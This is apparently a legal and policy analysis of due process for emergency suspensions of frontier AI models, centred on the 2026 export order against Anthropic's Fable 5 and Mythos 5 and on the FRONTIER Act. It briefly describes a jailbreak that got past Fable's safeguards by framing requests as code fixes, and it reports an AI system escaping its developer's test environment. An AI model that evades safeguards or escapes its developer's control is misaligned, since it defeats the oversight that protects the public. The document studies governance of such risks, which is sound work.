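Anthropic improved its filter by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. The settlement also has a downside for Fable's users, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

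The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models with important national-security capabilities, share news of serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued existing work.

Lutnick's explanation was brief. In his letter of 26 June, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He mentioned "significant progress" in the talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. When he lifted the remaining controls, he cited the export bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by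 the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Other developers could not tell from these statements which of Anthropic's concessions had been necessary.

One useful result was a draft scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic began developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

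- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion but perhaps high on the last, since asking a model to fix some code is not an obscure technique. An authority could set a score above which it may impose an interim suspension. Someone other than the developer would need to do the scoring.

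### Customers and foreign staff

According to Anthropic, Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, who lost it within hours. The company's other models kept running, so most customers could switch to Opus 4.8, though it might not have been an adequate substitute for a business that had built a product around Fable's extra abilities. Americans lost access too, even though the order did not cover them. With some notice, Anthropic might have been able to verify the citizenship of staff at its larger business customers and keep those accounts open.

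The shutdown also harmed security. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos to repair software, and Axios reported that losing it had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. An authority considering an interim suspension should weigh the harm from software flaws that would go unrepaired. The jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards, so a narrower order could have let vetted users keep Mythos 5 while Anthropic repaired Fable. Lutnick went partway towards this on 26 June by exempting selected partners and their foreign employees.

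Even Anthropic's own foreign employees could not lawfully use the models they worked on. Rozenshtein warned that a control of this kind could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter of 26 June let these employees use Mythos 5 again but, as Mayer Brown notes, did not deal with exemptions for Fable 5. They apparently remained barred from Fable 5 for four more days, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

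When the controls ended, Anthropic restored Fable on its own services first and promised to bring it back on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Customers who used Fable through a compute provider therefore had to wait for a second company to act.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the order that took the models offline, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), it expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models.

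The executive order instead sets up a voluntary framework. Developers may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agencies first have to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using tests of hacking ability that they had to develop by 1 August. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that the testing process is classified, so a developer may struggle to predict whether its model will be covered.

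On 26 June, while officials were still working on this framework, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos the same day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Semafor calls the partners "government-approved". OpenAI's own announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, describes them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" and calls the restriction a "short-term step" towards wider release.

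Critics say these events amount to a licensing system, although the executive order ruled one out. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one unnamed person told Axios, predicting that companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. An administration official, also unnamed, came close to confirming the licensing claim by saying that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. The statement is striking because the President had disclaimed preclearance less than two weeks earlier.

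From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence by law to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI did not need one to release GPT-5.6 more widely, because no known order made that unlawful. But OpenAI had just seen Lutnick impose a licence requirement on a competitor within hours, which made a government request hard to refuse. The official also told Axios that the administration did not consider other existing models national-security threats, so the unofficial requirement may have applied to very few companies.

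The government's role in deciding who could have Mythos 5 seems to have outlasted the order. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government about which other partners could have the model, even though it no longer needed a licence to share it. The company may have preferred to do this anyway, given how dangerous it considers the model. But a partner denied access would struggle to challenge the government's part in that decision, because there would be no official refusal to appeal.

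Many critics of the June order accept that the government needs some power to stop a release. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. The Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government, cited the episode as a reason for Congress to pass an AI governance law. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a review agency created by Congress. The agency would have to prove its case with an independently validated finding and a written decision, and its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline. Under those rules, Lutnick could not have kept Fable offline based on Amazon's report alone, and Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove.

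## What courts require before and after a suspension

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. A licence can count as property, in which case its holder is entitled to some fair procedure even if the licensing law provides none. The United States has no general licence for frontier models, so the guidance comes from cases about disability benefits, horse racing and banking.

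Not every licence counts as property. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a horse trainer's licence as property because New York law let officials suspend it only on proof of particular faults, such as negligence. A developer would have a much weaker claim to a property interest in its licence if the law let a regulator withdraw it at will.

### The three-factor test

The basic test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge was receiving federal disability benefits when officials reviewed his medical reports in 1972 and wrote to tell him that he seemed to have recovered. They gave their reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed one point by letter, but they stopped the payments. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing with witnesses before they did so.

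The Court rejected his claim after weighing three factors. The first is how much the person stands to lose. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk. The third is the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge would receive back pay if he won, and his benefits were not based on financial need. By contrast, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Court had required a full hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. Eldridge's case also depended on medical reports, which people can dispute effectively in writing.

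The government therefore does not always have to hold a trial before it acts. But Eldridge had already received the reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply. The Court described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

Evidence about an AI model is much like Eldridge's medical reports. It consists mostly of test results and logs, which a developer's engineers can probably challenge better on paper than by cross-examining a witness. But the developer's loss is harder to reverse than Eldridge's, because a developer that wins its case gets its licence back but not normally the revenue or customers it lost. A start-up with one product may be closer to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, since it might not survive until its case is decided.

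The Court also considered how often officials made mistakes. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions were reversed, while the government calculated an overall reversal rate of 3.3%. The Court treated such figures as relevant but not decisive. An AI regulator would have even less data, because there are so few frontier developers that it might handle only a handful of cases in a decade.

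### A worked example

Suppose an auditor reports that a licensed model is dangerous. All figures here are invented. The auditor has a 30% chance of being wrong. Suspension costs the developer $10 million a day, and a dangerous model causes $50 million of harm for each day it stays online. Giving the developer two days to reply in writing exposes a third of the auditor's mistakes, which cuts the chance of suspending a safe model to 20%. A full hearing normally takes 30 days and always reaches the right answer.

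| Procedure | Expected loss from suspending a safe model | Expected harm before suspension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend at once, then hold a 30-day hearing | 0.3 × $10m × 30 = $90m | $0 | $90m |
| Allow two days for a reply, suspend if still necessary, then hold a 30-day hearing | 0.2 × $10m × 30 = $60m | 0.7 × $50m × 2 = $70m | $130m |
| Hold the 30-day hearing before suspending | $0 | 0.7 × $50m × 30 = $1,050m | $1,050m |
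| Suspend at once, then hold a five-day hearing | 0.3 × $10m × 5 = $15m | $0 | $15m |

On these numbers, the regulator should suspend the model at once. The two-day reply saves the developer $30 million on average but costs the public $70 million. If the daily harm were $10 million, the reply would cost the public only $14 million and be worth allowing. The break-even point is a daily harm of about $21 million.

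Giving the developer a shorter time to reply might be worthwhile even when the danger is serious. If six hours were enough to expose the same mistakes, the expected harm from waiting would be about $9 million, well below the $30 million saved. Asking the developer for a quick answer therefore makes sense in all but the most urgent cases.

Holding the hearing after five days instead of 30 produces the biggest saving, reducing the expected loss by $75 million without leaving a dangerous model online. The example exaggerates this benefit because it assumes that a rushed hearing always reaches the right decision. Judges do not make this calculation, and they would not have reliable figures for it. But the example shows why the length of the wait after a suspension can matter as much as the procedure before it.

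### Acting first on an outside finding

On 22 June 1976, a horse called Be Alert came second in a race at Monticello Raceway in New York. Two days later, officials told its trainer, John Barchi, that a urine test had found a drug in the horse. He said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but officials suspended his licence for 15 days. State rules let them presume that he had drugged the horse or carelessly let someone else do it, unless he showed otherwise.

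The U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend Barchi before a full hearing. Officials needed only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the horse had been drugged and that Barchi was at least negligent. An expert's statement was enough for an interim suspension, "although untested and not beyond error". Barchi also had some opportunity to respond, since 16 days passed before the suspension began and he gave investigators his side of the story more than once.

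In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court went further in relying on outsiders' findings. In December 1986, a federal grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of a bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to his bank and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him the following month without a hearing, and the Court unanimously upheld its power to do so. A grand jury's finding of probable cause can justify an arrest, and the Court thought it should also justify a suspension when Congress had found that banks needed quick action.

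In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state university did not have to give a policeman notice or a hearing before suspending him without pay after his arrest on a drug charge.

An AI regulator could cite these cases to defend an interim suspension based on an outside report, but they do not support acting on every such report. The laboratory in Barchi's case worked for the state and followed a set procedure. The grand jury in Mallen's case was independent of the FDIC and had to apply a legal standard. An accredited auditor using a published test would offer similar assurance, but a rival company would not. The regulator should therefore have its own testers reproduce a rival's result before suspending a licence.

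*Mallen* is also an imperfect guide for AI regulation because it concerned banking, which depends on public confidence. The Court observed that an indictment could damage that confidence whether or not the officer was guilty. A false report about an AI model might cause bad publicity, but it would not make the model more dangerous, so the regulator's case would depend almost entirely on whether the report was right.

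### How soon the hearing must follow

New York could suspend Barchi before giving him a hearing, but he won his case because the state did not guarantee him a prompt one afterwards. State law set no date for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to reach a decision, so he was likely to serve his entire 15-day suspension before the state had to prove anything. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the hearing must "proceed and be concluded without appreciable delay". Once New York had suspended him, it had little reason to wait, and delay could only hurt an innocent trainer.

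Justice Brennan, writing for four members of the Court, explained that even a short suspension could be permanent in practice, because horse owners quickly found another trainer and often did not come back. Customers of a suspended AI model may also stay away once they have rebuilt their software around a competitor's.

Mallen lost on the same question. The banking statute required the FDIC to hold a hearing within 30 days of his request and decide within 60 days of the hearing. The FDIC had scheduled the hearing for 19 days after he asked, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable. It considered how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed it and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. It also thought a suspended officer has an interest in a careful decision, because an agency in a hurry will probably leave the suspension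 in place when in doubt.

The Court distinguished the cases partly by how reliable the outside finding was. A grand jury had found probable cause against Mallen, and if a criminal jury acquitted him, the FDIC would have to lift the suspension. The indictment had already harmed his reputation, so the suspension added little further harm. A developer facing an unconfirmed report has a better argument for a quick decision than Mallen did.

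*Mallen* also shows how a weak legal standard can make mistakes seem rare. The FDIC could suspend an indicted officer whose continued service "may pose a threat" to depositors. This standard was so easy to satisfy that the Court thought few suspensions would be wrong. If an AI law allowed suspension whenever a model "may" be dangerous, a developer could prove that its model was safe and still struggle to show that the original suspension was unlawful. The law should set a stricter test for continuing the suspension.

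These cases do not set a fixed number of days. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days with no hearing scheduled, which looks closer to Barchi's suspension than Mallen's. For a frontier model, 90 days could be a large part of its commercial life. A deadline of a week or two for the first hearing seems more suitable, with a separate deadline for the decision to prevent indefinite delay.

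The emergency power in New York's proposed AI licensing bill has no such deadline. It uses a general rule from state law, which the Court quoted in *Barchi*. A state court had already cancelled a racetrack vet's suspension under that rule because officials never found that an emergency required it. The rule can therefore protect a licence holder at the start of a case, but it requires only that proceedings be prompt, so the parties could still dispute when the case must end.

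### The warning required by statute

Section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* normally requires federal agencies to give a licence holder a written warning and a chance to comply before any hearing. A developer that repairs a faulty filter in time could therefore avoid a case.

An agency can skip this warning in the public interest. This exception is broad, and section 558(c) sets no deadline for a hearing after an agency uses it. The Constitution still requires a prompt hearing, even when Congress has exempted the agency from section 558(c), as it has for export controls.

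Section 558(c) also protects holders whose licences are about to expire. If the holder applies for renewal on time, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency makes a final decision. Without this rule, an agency could avoid revocation proceedings by letting a licence run out while it considered the application. A new AI law could keep the rule for ordinary renewals but let the regulator impose an interim suspension if it finds a danger before it decides.

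### Secret evidence

An authority may have evidence that it cannot safely publish. The leading American case on this problem concerns Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals. As Henderson (2014) writes in the appeals court's opinion, in March 2012 Ralls bought four American companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. The sites were near a US military installation, according to Lawfare. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, investigated the deal. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

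The appeals court held that the order had taken Ralls's property without due process. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), it sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond. JD Supra's *Shedding Light on CFIUS* quotes the minimum the court required: notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could still withhold classified material.

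Ralls had already met CFIUS and submitted evidence. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation* explains that this was not enough because Ralls did not know what worried the officials, so it could not address their concerns or dispute the facts behind them. A developer would have the same problem if it spent days explaining its general safety procedures without knowing that the regulator was worried about one particular jailbreak.

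A version of the same article on Mondaq reports that, after the ruling, the government gave Ralls a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents. This suggests that officials can sometimes disclose much more than they first think. But Ralls did not win a right to keep the companies, and a government that discloses its evidence can still reach the same decision.

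A regulator in the nerve-agent case could probably give the developer most of what it needs. To reproduce the result, the developer's engineers must know which version the auditor tested, how the test worked and what the model produced. The regulator could restrict any dangerous instructions to a few cleared employees. But if it classified the whole report, *Ralls* would offer little help, because the developer would have a right to see almost none of it.

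JD Supra's *DC Circuit Court's Surprising Ruling* explains that Ralls had a property interest because it had already completed its purchase. Most foreign buyers notify CFIUS before they complete a deal, so their position may be weaker. By the same reasoning, a developer with a licence and a model on sale has a better claim than one still applying for a licence.

### Are the due-process concerns negligible?

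*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal risks of requiring government approval for AI models, and its summary calls the due-process concerns "negligible". That is reasonable if the question is whether Congress can create a licensing system at all. The government licenses aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, and Mark and Scher see no fundamental constitutional right to develop new technology.

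Mark and Scher warn that a court may require a hearing before a developer loses its licence. They rely on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a case about a Georgia law that suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible claims. The Supreme Court held that the state must first check whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was at fault. Mark and Scher note that it is unclear how this would apply when the problem is a model's capabilities and no one is to blame.

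One argument is that courts would probably make an exception for imminent danger and let the government terminate a model's licence before a hearing. It relies on older cases that allowed officials to seize diseased food before a hearing, and on the claim that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than bad food. The comparison is persuasive if the model is uncontrollable, but in most disputes the developer denies this, and the second *Mathews* factor requires the court to consider the chance that officials are wrong.

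The argument also supports an interim suspension rather than termination, because ending the licence at once would protect the public no better than suspending it. The same applies to the New York bill's power of immediate revocation.

Mark and Scher recommend that the law define when a developer becomes entitled to a licence and what it can expect afterwards. They also suggest that licences expire unless renewed, so that no one acquires an indefinite right to operate. Renewals would let the regulator review a model regularly, but section 558(c) would keep many licences in force during the review unless Congress changed its renewal rule.

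Free-speech law could affect the procedure too. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI software and its output. If it does protect them, Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and that the government would have to justify a refusal. That last requirement could be a serious problem for proposals such as ControlAI's, which would make the developer prove that its model is safe.

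### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The first major court rulings on a government sanction against a frontier developer came from a contract dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later disagreed because Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

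In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation excluded its products from Pentagon systems and barred defence contractors from using them in work for the department. It did not suspend a licence, and Anthropic could still offer Claude to the public, while contractors could still use it for other customers.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws with different procedures. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers sensitive defence systems and does not require notice to the supplier. Section 4713 of Title 41 applies to federal agencies more widely and normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it. In an urgent threat to national security, the agency can exclude the supplier first, but it must then notify the supplier and consider its response as soon as practicable. Both laws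 require officials to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Anthropic sued in two courts because it faced two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain*, a repost under an ABC News headline, quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. She found no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

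On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but that the legal test before it depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use its control over Claude's design to block work the military considered necessary.

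Formosa Deportiva reports that the majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her objection concerned what counts as a supply-chain risk, so it would have applied even if the Pentagon's procedure had been flawless.

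Anthropic has said it is considering further review, which could mean asking the full appeals court to rehear the case or taking it to the Supreme Court. Press Rundown reports that the three-judge panel delayed the effect of its decision. Lin's ruling against the parallel designation was still in force when the appeals court ruled.

A future AI regulator would probably cite the September ruling, because it let officials act on a prediction about a company that the judges thought might have "noble intentions". But the precedent is limited, because a government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to stop a company from serving everyone else. A licence suspension would also take much more away from the developer, which should count in its favour under *Mathews*.

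The ruling on the second designation also took about seven months. Most developers could not keep a model offline that long, so the hearing before the regulator has to offer real protection on its own. Lin's findings are a good reason to require officials to state their evidence in writing at the start, because a political motive is easier to uncover when officials cannot come up with a technical reason later.

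### The right to be heard in Europe

European Union law has a stronger presumption in favour of hearing people first. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard "before any individual measure which would affect him or her adversely is taken". It also gives people access to their file, subject to confidentiality, and requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Article 41 binds EU institutions, including the European Commission. National authorities must respect similar rights of defence when they apply EU law.

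These rights still allow emergency action. In October 2001, a United Nations committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets because of that listing. In its 2008 *Kadi* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that officials did not have to warn him, because he could have moved the money. But they should have told him the grounds when they froze his assets or as soon as possible afterwards, and they never gave him the evidence against him. The Court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

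The Commission then sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. He challenged this decision too, and in 2013 the Court held that EU judges must check whether at least one sufficiently serious reason has a solid factual basis. The EU authority has to support its reasons, and the person on the list does not have to disprove them. By then, the UN had removed Kadi from its list, about 11 years after adding him.

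The Court also treated secret evidence differently from the American judges in *Ralls*. If an EU authority wants to withhold evidence from the person concerned, it can show the evidence to the judges, who decide whether security requires secrecy. If secrecy is required, the judges consider alternatives such as a summary and take into account that the person could not respond fully. If the authority will not show them the evidence, the judges must decide the case without it.

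*Kadi* is particularly useful for cross-border AI cases because the original finding came from a body outside the EU. Suppose American officials tell the European Commission that a model is dangerous but refuse to share their tests. The Commission might justify a brief emergency restriction. To keep the restriction in place under *Kadi*, it would need evidence the Court could examine, either from the Americans or from its own tests. EU courts have since faced a related question in banking, where a finding by US authorities led to the loss of a European licence.

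## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

When a statute doesn't specify how much procedure a developer is entitled to, courts decide. The FRONTIER Act would instead write the procedure into the statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model for up to 45 days based on a preliminary view of the danger, and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

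The bill would require large developers to register, but not to hold a licence. A "large" developer, meaning one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to file a yearly statement about its owners and offices and pay a fee. It could face a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating a frontier model without a current statement, but no official could refuse the statement or remove the company from the list. An emergency order would function as a suspension, and the bill has no equivalent of revocation.

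The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split the draft up by subject because it ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight committees. The draft's table of contents lists no emergency power. Between the draft and the bill, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline and an AI system escaped from its developer's test environment. A statement in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites the escape as a reason for the bill.

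### An "imminent catastrophic risk"

The Secretary may issue an order on finding that the development, deployment or internal use of a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

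- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The nerve-agent model would probably meet this test if its instructions work. The Fable 5 jailbreak is a harder case, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to explain how it could lead to a billion dollars of damage in one incident.

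Anthropic's main defence in June was that other companies' models could do the same things. That might not help under the bill, which excludes information that people can find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a rival chatbot's answers would not count. But the text also supports the developer's possible argument that help any member of the public can get from a rival is "publicly available", and so falls outside the first item on the list.

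The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be close but the harm perhaps does not. A model that can teach people to make nerve agents creates a risk today, even if nobody is planning an attack. A court might read more urgency into the word "imminent", but a Secretary who wanted to act early would have a good argument from the definition.

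### Which models and companies an order covers

An order can stop all or only some uses of a model. The Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access, or forbid the developer to run the model without a named safeguard. A partial order like this could have spared Mythos 5 in June. The Secretary could also halt training and internal use.

Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any model made by modifying the named model's weights, for example by fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model. Without this rule, a developer could retrain a suspended model slightly and release it under a new name. But if the developer retrains the nerve-agent model to refuse questions about chemistry, the rule also keeps the repaired version offline until the Secretary lifts the order. The Secretary could avoid this by limiting the order to versions that lack a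 working safeguard.

By default, an order also covers any model that the developer creates after receiving it and trains "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Developers often use an existing model's answers to train the next, so a single order could hold up a company's whole product line. The bill does not define "substantial part", and the order applies whether or not the new model has inherited the dangerous ability. But a smaller model trained on the same answers a week before the order would remain available unless the Secretary named it too, even if it had the same dangerous ability.

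The order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It also binds anyone else who knows about it and acts together with them in the suspended activity. A compute provider that kept hosting the model after seeing the order would therefore run a serious risk of violating it. Only the developer can ask for a hearing, even if the order also binds others. The order would not normally bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded an open model, or a rival that had trained its own model on the suspended model's answers.

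### From service to lapse

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent to allow it. In that case, the Secretary must serve the order with a written explanation of why there was no time, then promptly offer a chance to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum period of notice, so officials could argue that the 90 minutes they gave Anthropic in June would have been enough.

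Every order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, the reasons for the order, the restrictions and the timetable for complying with them. It must also state the criteria for lifting the restrictions and, if the developer could remove the danger, explain how. These requirements would have been useful in June, when officials gave several different accounts of what Anthropic had to do.

The table shows the longest possible timetable for a developer that requests a hearing on the last permitted day.

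| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 44 | Last full day for the Secretary to issue a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary has renewed it |

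An earlier hearing request brings the dates forward, because the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving it. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, if that is before day 45. A developer that requests a hearing on the day of service should therefore have a decision by day 30, and the provisional order should end by day 37. If the developer makes no request, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days have passed.

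### What happens if the Secretary does not decide

If a developer requests a hearing in time, the Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the request and while the provisional order is still in force. If the Secretary never decides, the provisional order expires on day 45 and the developer can put the model back online. The Secretary cannot issue the same order again, because a second provisional order against substantially the same activity requires "materially different" facts.

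However, missing the 30-day deadline may not prevent the Secretary from issuing a final order. Suppose the developer requests a hearing on day 5 and the Secretary decides on day 42, a week late. The provisional order is still in force, and the bill requires a decision before a final order but does not say the decision must be on time. The developer could argue in court that the delay made the final order unlawful, but the only date it can rely on is day 45, when the provisional order expires. A newly discovered jailbreak might also count as materially different facts, which would let the Secretary start another 45-day period.

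With an automatic end date, a dangerous model could be released because an official was slow. But the Secretary, not the developer, controls the timetable, and without an end date, officials with weak evidence could keep a model offline just by delaying the decision.

### The hearing

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase. Federal procurement rules use it for suspending government contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If it means the same here, the Secretary could win without showing that the danger is more likely than not.

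That standard is sensible for a 45-day halt but low for the final order that can follow. The Secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before issuing a final order, but the developer does not get a second hearing with a stricter test. The Secretary may appoint a hearing officer to conduct the first hearing, but the Secretary, who ordered the suspension, also decides whether it was justified. The bill does not specify what happens if the developer wins, although the Secretary has a separate duty to lift an order once the risk is gone.

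The developer's right to see the evidence is unusually strong. The Secretary must make available "all information" on which the order is based, with no exception for classified material, whereas *Ralls* guaranteed access only to unclassified evidence. This could cause difficulties when the evidence comes from abroad, because a foreign regulator might share its test results only if American officials promise to keep them from the developer. The Secretary would then have to reproduce the results independently or leave them out of the case.

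### No court before the final order

No court could review, pause or cancel a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one. If the provisional order lapses or the Secretary lifts it first, there would be no final order and so no judicial review. A provisional order as short as the 18-day June order would probably never be reviewed, and the Secretary would not have to publish it.

The bill's narrow exception for constitutional claims preserves claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether the exception also covers a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a developer for criticising the government, which is close to what Judge Rita Lin found in the Pentagon case. However, American courts are generally reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims altogether.

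The case for keeping courts out at first is that a judge might put a dangerous model back online before anyone had properly examined the evidence. The developer would also get a decision within 40 days if the Secretary met the deadline, well within the 90 days the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen*. But the same Secretary would make that decision, and a frontier model can lose many of its customers in 40 days. A reasonable compromise would let a judge quickly check that the order describes the right kind of danger and explains any lack of notice, while leaving the technical dispute to the hearing.

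After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible. Suing does not pause the order. The judge can set aside or stay a final order only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges normally grant temporary relief when a claim looks likely to succeed, so this wording seems to make a stay harder to get. The developer might have to win its whole case before the model could return.

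### Ending or defying an order

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new written finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can challenge a renewal in court, but it does not get another hearing before the Secretary. In principle, a series of renewals could keep a model offline for years. That would have much the same effect as revoking a licence, except that the government would have to justify the halt again every 90 days.

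The Secretary must lift an order, wholly or partly, when the developer meets the order's criteria or when lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary should answer within 14 days. The bill attaches no consequence to missing that deadline, so the order stays in force until it expires. After a refusal, the Secretary can reject later applications without a full review unless they present new facts.

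A company that disobeys an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each further day counts as a separate violation. Anyone who disobeys wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill's "very large" developers have revenue of more than $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty for each day would be more than twice its daily revenue. A much larger company might be able to afford the civil penalty, so the threat of prison would matter more to it. A developer also cannot ignore a final order and later argue in an enforcement case that the order was invalid.

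### When an auditor raises the alarm

To count as very large, a developer must also have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), which would report at least every six months. If the IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

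The referral does not suspend the model. The Secretary must make a preliminary determination before issuing a provisional order and a full written finding before issuing a final one. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, a final order must also include a technical assessment that applies them. The bill does not require the Secretary to respond to the referral, so the Secretary could leave it unanswered while the model stays online.

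The auditor (the IVO) and the Secretary also apply different tests. The auditor weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, and must make a referral only if the benefits do not outweigh the risk and the risk is imminent. The Secretary considers only whether there is an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that helps researchers develop many new medicines might therefore pass the auditor's test but still be open to suspension.

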